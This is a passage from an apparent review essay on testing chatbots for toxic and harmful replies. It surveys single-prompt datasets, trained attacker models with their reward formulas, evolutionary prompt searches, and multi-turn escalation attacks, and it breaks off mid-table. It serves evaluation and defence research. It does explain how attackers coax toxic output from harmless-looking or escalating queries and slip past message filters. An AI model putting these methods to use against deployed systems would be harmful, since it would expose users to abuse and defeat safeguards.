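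Without the instructions, Fable 5.1 passed slightly less often than its predecessors Claude Opus 5 (96.34%) and Claude Mythos 5 (97.09%). Most of the gap to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, and less of it from questions about disordered eating and targeted violence. In a typical failure, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related details. In one case, it declined to give a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases would have passed such replies, but Anthropic deliberately grades them strictly. Many of the failed replies discouraged drug use.

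OpenAI has largely stopped relying on easy requests to test its models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older standard tests had become relatively saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI replaced them with conversations based on difficult cases from real use that earlier models had handled badly. The new tests measure the rate of safe completion, the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's policies, so a model can pass by giving a partial or redirected answer as well as by refusing. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category, and OpenAI reports that it also refused fewer harmless requests. Because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty, the error rates don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

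Both models have successors, introduced in November 2026 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The general pattern is unlikely to depend on the version. Current chat models refuse or redirect the great majority of clearly harmful requests, even without the extra filters that companies add.

We know less about toxicity specifically, because these overall rates combine abuse with drugs, weapons and many other topics. They probably also leave out simple rudeness. A model that writes an insulting poem about a friend's cooking probably breaks no company's policy, so it could do this every time without lowering its score.

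### What refusal rates leave out

Direct requests make refusals easy to interpret because the tester knows what each prompt asks for. Repeating the same list of requests on a new model shows whether its training has improved or worsened. The results also give a baseline for testing whether the same goal becomes easier to reach over several turns.

But the score only covers prompts that contain something to refuse, so it doesn't show how a model will treat a user who asks a harmless question, such as how long to boil an egg.

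*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models with good refusal training can still produce hateful text. The team gave 23 recent models technical tasks that looked routine, with no openly harmful request and no harmful text to start from. The models produced 80,539 outputs that the team accepted as harmful, including 9,767 of hate and discrimination and 3,994 of harassment and defamation. Every model produced some harmful material in all 15 categories. These counts depend on how many runs the team made, so they aren't failure rates. The models wrote the hateful text as part of the task, not as an attack on the user.

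This is more direct evidence about large chatbots than the experiments by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, which showed that small models can retain the capacity for toxic text after training against it. Ma and colleagues also found that the models failed in different ways. On harassment, DeepSeek wrote step-by-step guides, Grok used openly hostile imagery and Kimi invented realistic personal details. An attack success rate would count all three as failures without distinguishing them, although only some of this material is toxic in its wording.

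More capable models covered a wider range of harmful subjects (the correlation between this range and a public ranking of general ability was 0.55). Their output also tended to be more severe, but that correlation was only 0.35 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.149).

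## Single prompts that look harmless

A chatbot has no reason to refuse a harmless question, and a filter on the user's message has no reason to block it. Toxic replies to such questions are rare, so researchers either generate text in bulk and count the toxic outputs, or train an attacker model to look for prompts that cause them.

### Toxic endings to harmless openings

Gehman and colleagues built the RealToxicityPrompts dataset to measure how often language models produce toxic text. They took about 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, cut each one in half and kept the first half as a prompt. They counted 77,272 of these prompts as non-toxic because Perspective API scored their toxicity below 0.5. Five pretrained models then each generated 25 short continuations of every prompt.

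The team's main measure, expected maximum toxicity, uses only the worst of the 25. If $P$ is the set of prompts and $T(r_{p,j})$ is the score of the $j$-th continuation of prompt $p$, then

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \max_{1 \le j \le 25} T(r_{p,j})$$

Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 for toxicity and one scores 0.9. Their average is only 0.084, but the prompt contributes 0.9 to expected maximum toxicity. This measure therefore describes the worst that a user might see in 25 tries, and more tries would raise it.

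For the non-toxic prompts, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.58 across the five models, and between 44% and 60% of these prompts drew at least one toxic continuation. The rate for GPT-2 was 48%, compared with 33% when it wrote without a prompt. The model set to write like Wikipedia was much less toxic than the others without a prompt, but 44% of the non-toxic prompts still drew at least one toxic continuation from it. Preventing GPT-2 from using any word on a list of offensive terms lowered its rate only to 43%.

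As with unprompted text, the rate for single continuations is much lower. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a 48% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries would mean that about 2.6% of GPT-2's individual continuations were toxic. The true share must be somewhat higher, because some prompts are riskier than others and the worst produce many toxic continuations each.

Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so their prompts aren't a fair sample of ordinary writing. Half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the first halves, which served as the prompts, did. So at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are the openings of sentences that were toxic as a whole. These prompts look harmless, but a model that has learned how such sentences usually go on may well continue them with abuse.

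The team found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for toxicity from each of the five models. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while the nontoxic ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase. Quotation marks may matter because quoted speech tends to be ruder than the prose around it.

Newer models do this much less. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ran the first 1,000 prompts of the dataset 100 times each through each of two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller OLMo-2-1B. Most prompts never led to a toxic output, and only 0.6% of OLMo's outputs were toxic. A few prompts led to toxic outputs far more often than average. With one unfinished sentence, which breaks off inside a quotation about Trump supporters, Llama produced toxic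 text in 27 of 100 runs and OLMo in only 3.

The fall from 2.6% or more to 0.6% is probably real, since the 1,000 prompts include some toxic ones, which should have pushed the newer figure up. The size of the fall is uncertain because Goethals and colleagues used a different classifier. Cleaner training data seems a likelier cause of the low rate than the safety tuning after pretraining that they credit, because the model files they link to are the pretrained versions.

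They also tested which words in a prompt were responsible by replacing words with underscores and running the prompt again. One opening concerned a news site's article about the Confederate flag, and Llama continued it with toxic text 9 times in 100. Hiding the first word, "Under", reduced this to zero. The word is innocuous, and the underscores may also have contributed by making the opening look less like ordinary prose. But if such a small change can remove the problem, a prompt passing a test is little evidence that its close paraphrases would pass too.

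### Forum posts that drew abuse from chatbots

A continuation isn't quite a reply, since the model may just be finishing an unpleasant sentence that somebody else began. Si and colleagues tested actual chatbots. They took a million posts from /pol/, the politics board of the forum 4chan, and another million from Reddit, then sent those with 5 to 20 words to BlenderBot-small (about 90 million parameters) and TwitterBot (over 700 million). The table gives their results for the two political sources. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's four categories.

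| Posts and chatbot | Harmless query, toxic reply (share of all pairs) | Toxic query, toxic reply (share of all pairs) | Toxic replies per 100 harmless queries | Toxic replies per 100 toxic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/, BlenderBot-small | 5.21% | 3.17% | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| /pol/, TwitterBot | 2.68% | 4.30% | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| Reddit politics, BlenderBot-small | 0.97% | 1.04% | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Reddit politics, TwitterBot | 1.46% | 2.09% | 1.7 | 13.1 |

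Harmless queries led to 62% of BlenderBot-small's toxic replies to /pol/ (top row), so a filter that blocked every toxic query would have missed most of the toxic replies. Harmless queries led to more of these replies because they outnumbered toxic queries by about 2.5 to 1. Each toxic query was still more likely to get a toxic reply.

Si and colleagues then looked at the harmless /pol/ queries that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot-small. Many were questions, and words about race, gender and politics were common. They did not compare these counts with counts for queries that drew polite replies, and political words will be common in any sample from a politics board. Reddit data provide some independent support for a link with politics, because posts from its politics forum drew more toxic replies than posts about films, world news or funny pictures.

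Other queries had no sensitive topic. Somebody asked what a conversation had been about, and BlenderBot-small replied that "it was about how you are a bad person." The query scored 0.051 for toxicity and the reply 0.676. Si and colleagues suggest that a vague question combined with a rare word can make the model produce more or less random text, some of which is abusive. That seems plausible for a model this small, but they didn't test it.

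### A generator of harmless-looking queries

Si and colleagues trained GPT-2 to predict the next token in the harmless /pol/ posts that had drawn toxic replies, and called the resulting attacker model ToxicBuddy. It learns to write queries like those posts, without seeing the target's replies during training. The team sampled 3,000 new queries for each test, and at least 92% of them scored as non-toxic.

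The results against the original chatbots were uneven. With queries modelled on TwitterBot's failures, 23.47% of all pairs were a harmless query with a toxic reply from TwitterBot, up from 2.68% with the forum posts. The same procedure gave 2.70% for BlenderBot-small, about half its rate with the forum posts. Si and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot-small is so sensitive to exact wording that an imitation of a successful query often fails, which fits the experiment with the hidden "Under".

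Two more selective methods raised TwitterBot's rate further. Starting each query with one of the 30 most common three-word openings among successful posts gave a rate of 32.60%, and training only on the groups of posts that had drawn the most toxic replies gave 37.67%. Both methods also made the queries more alike.

The team also tried the queries modelled on TwitterBot's failures on three chatbots that had not been used in the training. The rate was 3.27% for BlenderBot-medium, 6.67% for BlenderBot-large and 8.27% for DialoGPT. The rates for hostile queries that people had written to provoke chatbots were lower, at 2.01%, 3.50% and 1.69% respectively.

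That comparison favors the generator because the rate counts only pairs in which the query is non-toxic, so an openly rude query can't count as a success however abusive the reply. When average toxicity is measured across all replies, the human queries drew slightly more toxic replies from both BlenderBots (0.152 to 0.142 and 0.206 to 0.180), and only DialoGPT replied more abusively to the generated ones. The generator's achievement was to draw replies nearly as toxic as those to deliberate provocation, using queries that looked much milder.

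The measured rate of toxic replies here also depends on how they are judged. Perspective API detected toxic replies to harmless queries in 8.27% of DialoGPT's pairs, but a second classifier flagged only 3.70% of its replies as unsafe, and none of them contained an item from a list of offensive words and phrases.

### Learning from the target's replies

ToxicBuddy copies past successes. Perez and colleagues let their attacker model learn from new ones, by reinforcement learning. If $r(x,y)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply $y$ to a question $x$ is offensive, training in outline maximises

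$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1-r(x,y))\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first part is the average reward. A reply that the classifier considers 50% likely to be offensive earns 0.69, and one at 99% earns 4.6, so the attacker gains most from replies that the classifier rates as almost certainly offensive. The second part is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probability distribution $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, its distribution before this training. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Text without a question mark earns a fixed reward of −3.

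With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the attacker settled on asking what the target would do if it were invisible. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the questions, and this one trick accounted for the success rate of over 40%. The attacker kept repeating itself because the objective rewards a copy of a successful question as much as the original, and the penalty only discourages moving far from the starting point. When Perez and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.4, the questions became about as varied and as effective as a set written by paid human attackers.

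Most of the questions were inoffensive. The team's classifier labeled 2.3% of the untrained attacker's questions as offensive, compared with up to 19% after reinforcement learning trained the attacker for success and 36% of the questions written by people.

The untrained attacker's questions give the clearest examples of this route. When asked what advice it would give if the user could travel back in time, the Gopher chatbot called the user an idiot for asking an AI. It tended to give vulgar replies to questions about embarrassing moments. When asked what had last made it laugh, it repeated a joke about dyslexic people. Perez and colleagues found that joke 546 times in the chatbot's training data, so the abuse can be traced to a source in at least this case.

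### Adding a reward for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues introduced curiosity-driven red teaming in 2024 to stop attackers from repeating themselves. Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, describe it as a development of the approach above, with extra rewards for novelty and randomness. In outline, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + \lambda_N N(x) - \lambda_E \ln \pi(x)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

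$N(x)$ is high when a prompt differs from earlier ones in wording or meaning. The term $-\ln\pi(x)$ is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, which keeps its prompts varied. The weights $\lambda_N$, $\lambda_E$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts. Suppose that $\lambda_N$ is 0.5 and the other terms are equal. An old prompt with $r = 0.9$ and no novelty gets a reward of 0.9, while a new prompt with $r = 0.6$ and a novelty of 0.8 gets 1.0. The new prompt therefore gets the higher reward even though it works less well.

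Lee and Lee think that combining variety and toxicity in one reward causes trouble, so their method, ToxiPrompt, separates them. In the first stage, the attacker learns only to write prompts that differ from each other, and another model paraphrases them for more variety. In the second stage, the attacker learns to draw toxic replies. It also gets a small reward for novelty and a penalty for straying from the first-stage attacker, and this penalty weakens as training proceeds. They keep the version with the highest harmonic mean of variety and toxicity, an average that is low if either one is low.

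ToxiPrompt was compared with four earlier methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. Variety was measured by Self-BLEU, which is high when prompts share many word sequences. ToxiPrompt's prompts had a Self-BLEU of 0.030 and drew an average toxicity of 0.651. CALM, the best of the earlier methods, had a Self-BLEU of 0.232 and a toxicity of 0.610, while curiosity-driven red teaming had 0.466 and 0.158. Such a high Self-BLEU is strange for a method designed to produce variety. The result comes from a competing team's rerun on a very small model, so it is weak evidence against the original method.

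The toxicity figures use the worst of several replies to each prompt, as in RealToxicityPrompts. Human judges also rated ToxiPrompt's replies more harmful than CALM's, at 0.850 versus 0.517 on average, but they saw only 20 replies per method, sampled from its 30 most harmful.

ToxiPrompt provides very little evidence about harmless-looking prompts. It starts from human attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, filtered to keep the harmful ones. The five most successful prompts that Lee and Lee print are jumbles of sexual words in several languages, mixed with scraps of computer code. A filter on the user's message could easily stop these. The excellent variety score may even be partly due to the jumbling, because strings of unrelated words rarely share sequences with each other.

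In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell describe an evolutionary search that doesn't require training the attacker. It starts with a population of prompts, makes altered copies, tests them on the target and keeps those that draw the most toxic replies. It can alter a prompt by replacing a word with its opposite, adding a negation or introducing typing errors, and it can also combine two earlier prompts. The search starts from 100 harmful questions and runs for 50 generations, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both attacker and target and Perspective API as the judge.

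Small vocabulary changes made the most efficient use of the available tests. The attacker model often refused or produced something unusable when asked to rewrite whole prompts, and did so more than half the time when asked to add typing errors. For every kind of alteration, the average altered prompt drew a less toxic reply than the prompt it was made from, so the search advanced only by keeping the rare ones that drew a more toxic reply.

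Even the exceptions drew fairly mild replies. Over ten runs, the search produced 437 distinct prompts in its top, or "elite", group. Replies from the model they were evolved for had an average toxicity of 0.342 and a maximum of 0.603, and most scored below the usual threshold of 0.5. When Shelar and Desell tried the same prompts on six other chat models, the averages fell to between 0.158 and 0.240.

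ToxiPrompt's 0.651 also came from a chat model, so ToxSearch's lower score doesn't show that chat models now resist single-message searches for toxicity. The two scores aren't comparable, since ToxSearch tests each prompt once and ToxiPrompt takes the worst of several replies from a smaller model. ToxSearch also starts from questions about manipulation and discrimination, which a model can answer harmfully in civil language, and Perspective API would give such an answer a low score.

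### Rewarding prompts that people might plausibly write

A novel prompt isn't necessarily realistic. Hardy and colleagues addressed realism in ASTPrompter, which uses adaptive stress testing, a method from the testing of self-driving cars and aircraft systems. Almost any system will fail under absurd enough conditions, so the method looks for the most likely conditions that make it fail. For a language model, that means looking for prompts to which the target model itself assigns a high probability.

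The attacker continues a piece of ordinary Reddit conversation, and the target continues from there. If $T$ is a classifier's score, $p$ is the attacker's text with $N$ tokens, and $r$ is the target's continuation, the reward is

$$R = a\,T(r) + b\,T(p + r) + c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P_{\text{target}}(p_i \mid \text{preceding text})$$

The last part is the average log-likelihood of the attacker's text under the target model. It is always negative and equals minus the logarithm of the perplexity, so less likely text receives a larger penalty. The default weights in the paper's appendix are $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, but the main comparison in the later version uses $c = 0.25$.

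The choice of $c$ can decide which prompt ranks higher. For example, a garbled prompt that draws a very toxic reply might have $T(r) = 0.9$, $T(p+r) = 0.95$ and an average log-likelihood of −6 (a perplexity of about 400). A plainer prompt might have 0.6 for both toxicity scores and an average log-likelihood of −3 (a perplexity of about 20).

| Weight $c$ | Garbled prompt | Plain prompt | Higher reward |
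|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.375 | 0.900 | Garbled |
| 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.600 | Garbled |
| 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.150 | Plain |

The toxicity terms favour the garbled prompt by 0.475, and the likelihood term favours the plain one by $3c$. The plain prompt therefore scores better overall when $c$ exceeds about 0.158.

During training, the attacker writes two alternative texts at each step and the target continues both. The method ranks the two texts by reward and adjusts the attacker towards the better one. This repeats for up to three turns, though Hardy and colleagues are testing short stretches of running text, not conversations with a chat assistant.

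#### Two versions with opposite results

The January 2025 version of the paper scores toxicity with Detoxify, and the September 2025 version scores unsafe content with Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for a broad list of harms. Both versions include tests on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, with a comparison model that the team simply fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Version | What counts as success | ASTPrompter | Fine-tuned comparison | Whose prompts were likelier? |
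|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Toxic reply (Detoxify) | 8.03% | 14.0% | ASTPrompter's |
| September 2025 | Unsafe reply (Llama Guard 3) | 39.0% | 7.4% | The comparison's, slightly |

The two versions give different results for which attacker succeeds more often and which writes more likely text. The change of classifier probably explains much of the difference in success. Detoxify is biased towards profanity, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge, and is poor at detecting the implicit toxicity that Llama-3.1-8B often produces. In one example, the starting text was a remark that somebody had replied to the wrong commenter. Within three turns, the target had produced a passage that contained no slurs but blamed Muslims for most terrorism and called fear of them understandable.

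In the September version, the prompts from ASTPrompter and the fine-tuned model are close in likelihood. Their average log perplexities were 3.667 and 3.527, which correspond to perplexities of about 39 and 34. The average was 3.067 (about 21) for an untrained attacker and 4.275 (about 72) for prompts written by people. The abstract reports that ASTPrompter succeeds about five times as often as earlier methods, with prompts 2.1 times as likely. These two figures seem to come from comparisons with different methods. The fivefold gain is over the fine-tuned model, while the factor of 2.1 matches the gap in likelihood between ASTPrompter and AdvPrompter, another automated attacker, which succeeded only 5.7% of the time.

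#### Success against likelihood

The September version varies $c$ from 0 to 1 and plots the results. As $c$ falls, the attacker succeeds more often and its text becomes less likely. No single value is best, so a red team has to decide how much realism to give up for each extra failure it finds.

When the team removed the likelihood term entirely in its experiments with GPT-2, the attacker produced the least realistic text of any version, which quickly turned into a list of sexual terms and swear words. Even with the term, the text could still collapse into unstructured abuse when GPT-2 was the target, while with the larger GPT-2 XL it stayed on a topic such as economic privilege, because a better model's estimates of what text is likely are closer to a person's.

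Hardy and colleagues also found that, for every method they tried, the more likely prompts were more successful. This is compatible with the trade-off between likelihood and success. Among the prompts a given attacker writes, the fluent ones work better, but an attacker trained only for success will still drift towards strange text, because strange text that works receives the full reward and its strangeness isn't penalised.

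#### Likely prompts can still be hostile

The reward doesn't penalize toxic prompts, and the term with weight $b$ even encourages them. The strategies that Hardy and colleagues describe are consistent with this. Their attackers swore, introduced sexual content that was often violent, or brought up Donald Trump, abortion or gun control. In the September results, 57.1% of prompt-and-reply pairs were unsafe, against 39.0% of replies alone. So in at least 18% of cases, the pair crossed the threshold but the reply alone did not. Some of these may be cases of combined toxicity, but many are probably just unsafe prompts.

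Tests across models support the same conclusion. Hardy and colleagues trained an attacker from each of four pretrained models and tested every attacker against every target. The choice of target made hardly any difference. The attacker built from Mistral-7B drew unsafe text 66% to 76% of the time, while the one built from TinyLlama did so 6% to 7% of the time. They suspect that Mistral's pretraining lacked the safety measures that Meta applied to Llama, which would make Mistral more likely to write unsafe text. If the attacker's text is already unsafe, any pretrained model is likely to continue it with more unsafe text.

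### What these searches can tell us about chat assistants

ASTPrompter's targets were all pretrained models, and its definition of "likely" depends on that. A pretrained model might well have generated the attacker's text itself, so a likely prompt is one that could arise without an attacker. A chat assistant doesn't write its user's messages, and what a user is likely to type may differ from what is likely to come next on a web page or in a Reddit thread. Hardy and colleagues leave chat models to future work. They intend their prompts mainly as examples to train against at an early stage, which they tried briefly on GPT-2.

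A search for harmless-looking prompts would need some changes to work against a chat model, such as starting from real user questions, discarding any prompt that a classifier scores as toxic, and measuring likelihood with a model of what users write. People would also have to read the successes, since a search can exploit the classifier's mistakes instead of the target model's.

ToxiPrompt and ToxSearch attack chat models, but they start from harmful requests and never require the prompts to become harmless. The best evidence for insults in answer to innocent questions still comes from the Gopher chatbot, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, which are several years old. GPT-4 gave very few high-scoring responses to ordinary instructions, which suggests that the rate of such responses in later chat models is very low when nobody is searching for them. It is not known how far a determined search could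 raise that rate using only questions that nobody would think to refuse.

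## Conversations that a user steers towards toxicity

A chat model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far. If $x_t$ is the user's message in turn $t$ and $y_t$ is the model's reply, then

$$y_t \sim p(y \mid x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_t)$$

so each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. A tester who sends a single prompt only has to choose a sentence. In a conversation, she reads each reply before deciding what to write next, so she is choosing a path, and there are a great many paths. With just two possible replies to each message and two possible follow-ups to each reply, a conversation with six replies can take $2^{11}$, or 2,048, different courses.

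A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to produce toxic output, just as 25 passages from GPT-2 gave more chances than one. A high failure rate per conversation therefore does not by itself show that steering works. Stronger evidence would be that later replies are more toxic than earlier ones, and that the same number of separate prompts produces fewer toxic replies.

### Later replies are more often offensive

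One study found almost 30 times as much profanity in conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot as in conversations between people. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) cite this study as a reason to test chatbots against hostile users. They asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a chatbot while trying to goad it into an offensive reply. Most of the chatbots were versions of BlenderBot, some with added safety measures. Most of the 5,784 conversations had about 14 messages. The worker marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels.

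*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) includes this collection among the datasets for a challenge on evaluating chatbots, and describes 40% of its messages as offensive. That figure includes the workers' messages. The chatbots wrote about a third of the offensive messages, so roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive. But 79% of the conversations contained at least one offensive reply, according to counts in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a longer and earlier version of the same work.

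Xu and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an offensive reply changed with its position in the conversation. The coefficient was 0.14 per message, so each message multiplies the odds by $e^{0.14}$, or about 1.15. The seventh reply comes 12 messages after the first, so its odds of being offensive are about 5.4 times as high. A chatbot with a 10% chance of an offensive first reply would have a 37% chance by its seventh.

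The team thinks this happened because workers discovered the weak points of the chatbot they were talking to. But the workers' messages also became more offensive as they went on. The chatbots answered about a third of offensive messages offensively, compared with 12.9% of safe ones, so some of the increase may be due to this change in the workers' messages. Xu and colleagues warn against expecting the same increase in conversations where nobody is trying to provoke the chatbot.

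Many workers began by swearing, so the team rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. Workers then wrote fewer offensive messages but got more offensive replies.

A conversation is harder to reuse as a test than a prompt, because the user's second message responds to a reply that a new model may never give. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by showing each model excerpts from the same 180 recorded conversations and asking people to judge its next reply. The plain version of BlenderBot gave a safe reply 55% of the time and GPT-2 59.4%. In live conversations, 29.4% of the same BlenderBot's replies were offensive, compared with 45% on the recorded excerpts. The rate may be higher on the excerpts partly because other chatbots had often already said something offensive in them. A fixed test starts every model from the same point in a conversation, but it can't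 show whether the model's own replies would have led there.

### Attacks by a model instead of a person

Perez and colleagues had Gopher play the hostile user as well as the chatbot. The two sides took turns for up to eight messages each, and the attacker saw the whole conversation before writing its next message. The team generated 4,000 conversations with each of four methods:

- The attacker had an instruction to provoke the chatbot subtly.
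- The attacker had the same instruction, but its opening message was one of the questions from the team's single-prompt tests.
- The instruction came with two example conversations from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, chosen from those with at least seven offensive chatbot replies.
- For a non-adversarial comparison, both sides used the written introduction that normally cast Gopher as an assistant, with no instruction to provoke.

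The share of offensive replies tended to rise over the conversation with all three adversarial methods. Perez and colleagues report this rise only for these methods, which is consistent with the warning about the human data. Some conversations began harmlessly and turned offensive later, so a test that stopped after the first reply would have missed them.

The classifier used as the judge may have exaggerated the trend. It was trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, and the team found that it had learned to judge messages partly by their position. In the training data, people wrote all the odd-numbered messages and were offensive more often than the chatbots, so the classifier flagged too many odd-numbered messages. The team corrected for this when it scored the attacker's messages. Late replies were also offensive more often in the training data, and the classifier could have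 learned that pattern too.

The team also found that the chance of an offensive reply rose with the number of offensive replies before it. They conclude that developers should end offensive conversations as early as possible. The advice is sensible, but the pattern could arise even if no reply influenced the next. Suppose that half of all conversations are on touchy subjects, where each reply has a 50% chance of being offensive, and that the chance is 10% in the other half. The overall rate is 30%, but the chance that the next reply is offensive is 43% after one offensive reply and 48% after two, only because each offensive reply makes it more likely that the subject is touchy.

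### Toxic replies to non-toxic messages

In both of these studies, the user could be openly offensive. *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) focuses on conversations in which the message just before the toxic reply is not toxic. Its attack, called ToxicChat, is unrelated to a later dataset of the same name, which researchers use to test how well systems detect toxic messages from users.

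In their preliminary study, they took queries from ToxicBuddy, Si and colleagues' generator, and kept only those that had not drawn a toxic reply when sent alone. The team arranged these into 50 sequences of five and sent each sequence as one conversation to DialoGPT and two sizes of BlenderBot. As before, a Perspective API score above 0.5 counted as toxic. One example with DialoGPT went as follows.

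| Query | Score of the reply when the query is asked alone | Score of the reply in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.341 | 0.666 |

All five replies score below the threshold when the queries are asked separately. In the sequence, the scores rise at every step and the last reply crosses the threshold. The first reply has the same score in both columns because no messages come before it. Earlier messages don't always raise the score, since the second reply scored much lower in the sequence than alone.

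This shows that a sequence can end in a toxic reply even when tests of its separate parts find no toxicity. It is weak evidence that the sequence caused the toxicity, though. Chen and colleagues set DialoGPT to choose its words partly at random, so the fifth query might have scored differently if they had asked it alone a second time.

Across the 50 sequences, the conversations that turned toxic differed from the others mainly in how much more toxic the replies were than the queries. For BlenderBot, this gap averaged about 0.5. That seems too large to come only from replies that scored below 0.5, so the average probably includes the final toxic reply, which would make some of the difference inevitable. The team still concluded that queries work better in ascending order of toxicity, and built an attacker designed to escalate.

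#### Training an attacker to escalate

Chen and colleagues trained a copy of DialoGPT to act as the attacker, using 1,000 artificial conversations, each made from ten online comments ordered from least to most toxic. The comments had no logical connection, so the attacker could learn a pattern of rising hostility but not how to lead someone through an argument.

The order of the training comments made a large difference. Against a DialoGPT of the same size, the attacker drew a toxic reply in 42% of conversations, compared with 10% for an attacker trained on comments in random order. For toxic replies to non-toxic queries, the rates were 13% and 7%. Each figure comes from about 100 conversations, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

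The team also looked for opening messages that would lead to toxic replies. They ran 500 trial conversations and collected 205 openings that were eventually followed by a toxic reply. Only 37 of these drew a toxic reply when sent alone, and Chen and colleagues stress that single-prompt tests would have missed the other 82%. They may be giving the openings too much credit, because the attacker wrote the rest of each conversation and some openings may have contributed nothing.

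The next table shows how the attacker performed with these openings against three chatbots it had not been trained with. Figures are percentages of five-turn conversations.

| Target | Attacker: any toxic reply | Attacker: toxic reply to a non-toxic query | Openly offensive messages: any toxic reply | Everyday conversation: any toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-small | 67% | 11% | 76% | 0% |
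| BlenderBot-large | 34% | 10% | 24% | 2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 65% | 12% | 3% (doubtful) | 0% |

The 3% figure is doubtful because the paper also reports 6% for toxic replies to non-toxic queries in the same test, and those replies should be only a part of the 3%.

Hostile messages from the attacker contributed a great deal to the best rate, 67%. The attacker's queries to BlenderBot-small had an average toxicity of 0.47, just under the threshold, so many of them must have been toxic. In 56 of the 67 successful conversations, every toxic reply followed a toxic query. These conversations may have started innocently, but the attacker was sending overtly harmful prompts by the time they succeeded. Plain abuse did at least as well against this chatbot, succeeding 76% of the time.

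The 10% to 12% in the third column is a better measure of how well steering works without open hostility. It is clearly above the 0% to 2% for everyday conversation. However, messages people wrote for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project also reached 12% against DialoGPT-large, even though no attacker adapted them to the replies. All three targets are small chatbots from before 2023. The team also tried two defences, and neither stopped the attack completely.

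### One conversation or several separate attempts

An attacker gets several chances to draw a toxic reply, whether by holding one conversation or by sending several unrelated prompts. In tests of Si and colleagues' ToxicBuddy on BlenderBot-large, 6.67% of single queries were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply. At that rate, five separate queries would have a 29% chance of at least one success if they were independent. The steered conversations had a 10% success rate over five turns.

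This comparison isn't fair, because many of the messages in the steered conversations were toxic and so could not count. But it still means we can't conclude from Chen and colleagues' results that a conversation is more effective than the same number of fresh attempts.

*Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on the same four chat models, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, using 100 harmful questions. Another model scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and each attack received the score of its most harmful reply. Asking the question once gave an average score of 1.07.

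| Method | Replies available | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1 | 1.07 |
| Separate single messages, each revised after the last reply | 5 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary steered conversations (two versions) | 5 | 1.52 and 1.74 |
| Steered conversation with several candidate messages per turn | 25 | 2.07 |

Conversations were more effective than the direct question at drawing harmful replies, but five revised single messages were slightly more effective than either kind of ordinary conversation. The most harmful replies came from the method that tried five messages at every turn and continued with whichever drew the worst reply, though it also had five times as many chances. Much of the advantage of these conversations over a single question therefore seems to come from being able to try again and learn from the reply.

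When the model Mixtral played both attacker and target, the benefit of extra turns shrank after the third or fourth. Better-aligned targets were harder to attack. Even 2.07 is a low score on a scale that goes up to 5, and it measures harmful output in general, not toxicity.

### Persistence over fifty replies

Few tests go beyond ten turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight chat models in conversations of up to 51 replies. The models, whose parameters anyone can download, were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Every conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request.

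The table shows the share of replies at each depth that the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled safe. Depth counts individual messages, starting at 0 with the opening request, so the model's first reply is at depth 1 and the user's follow-up is at depth 2. A reply at depth $d$ is reply number $(d+1)/2$, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first.

| Model and request | Depth 1 (first reply) | Depth 11 (sixth reply) | Depth 101 (fifty-first reply) |
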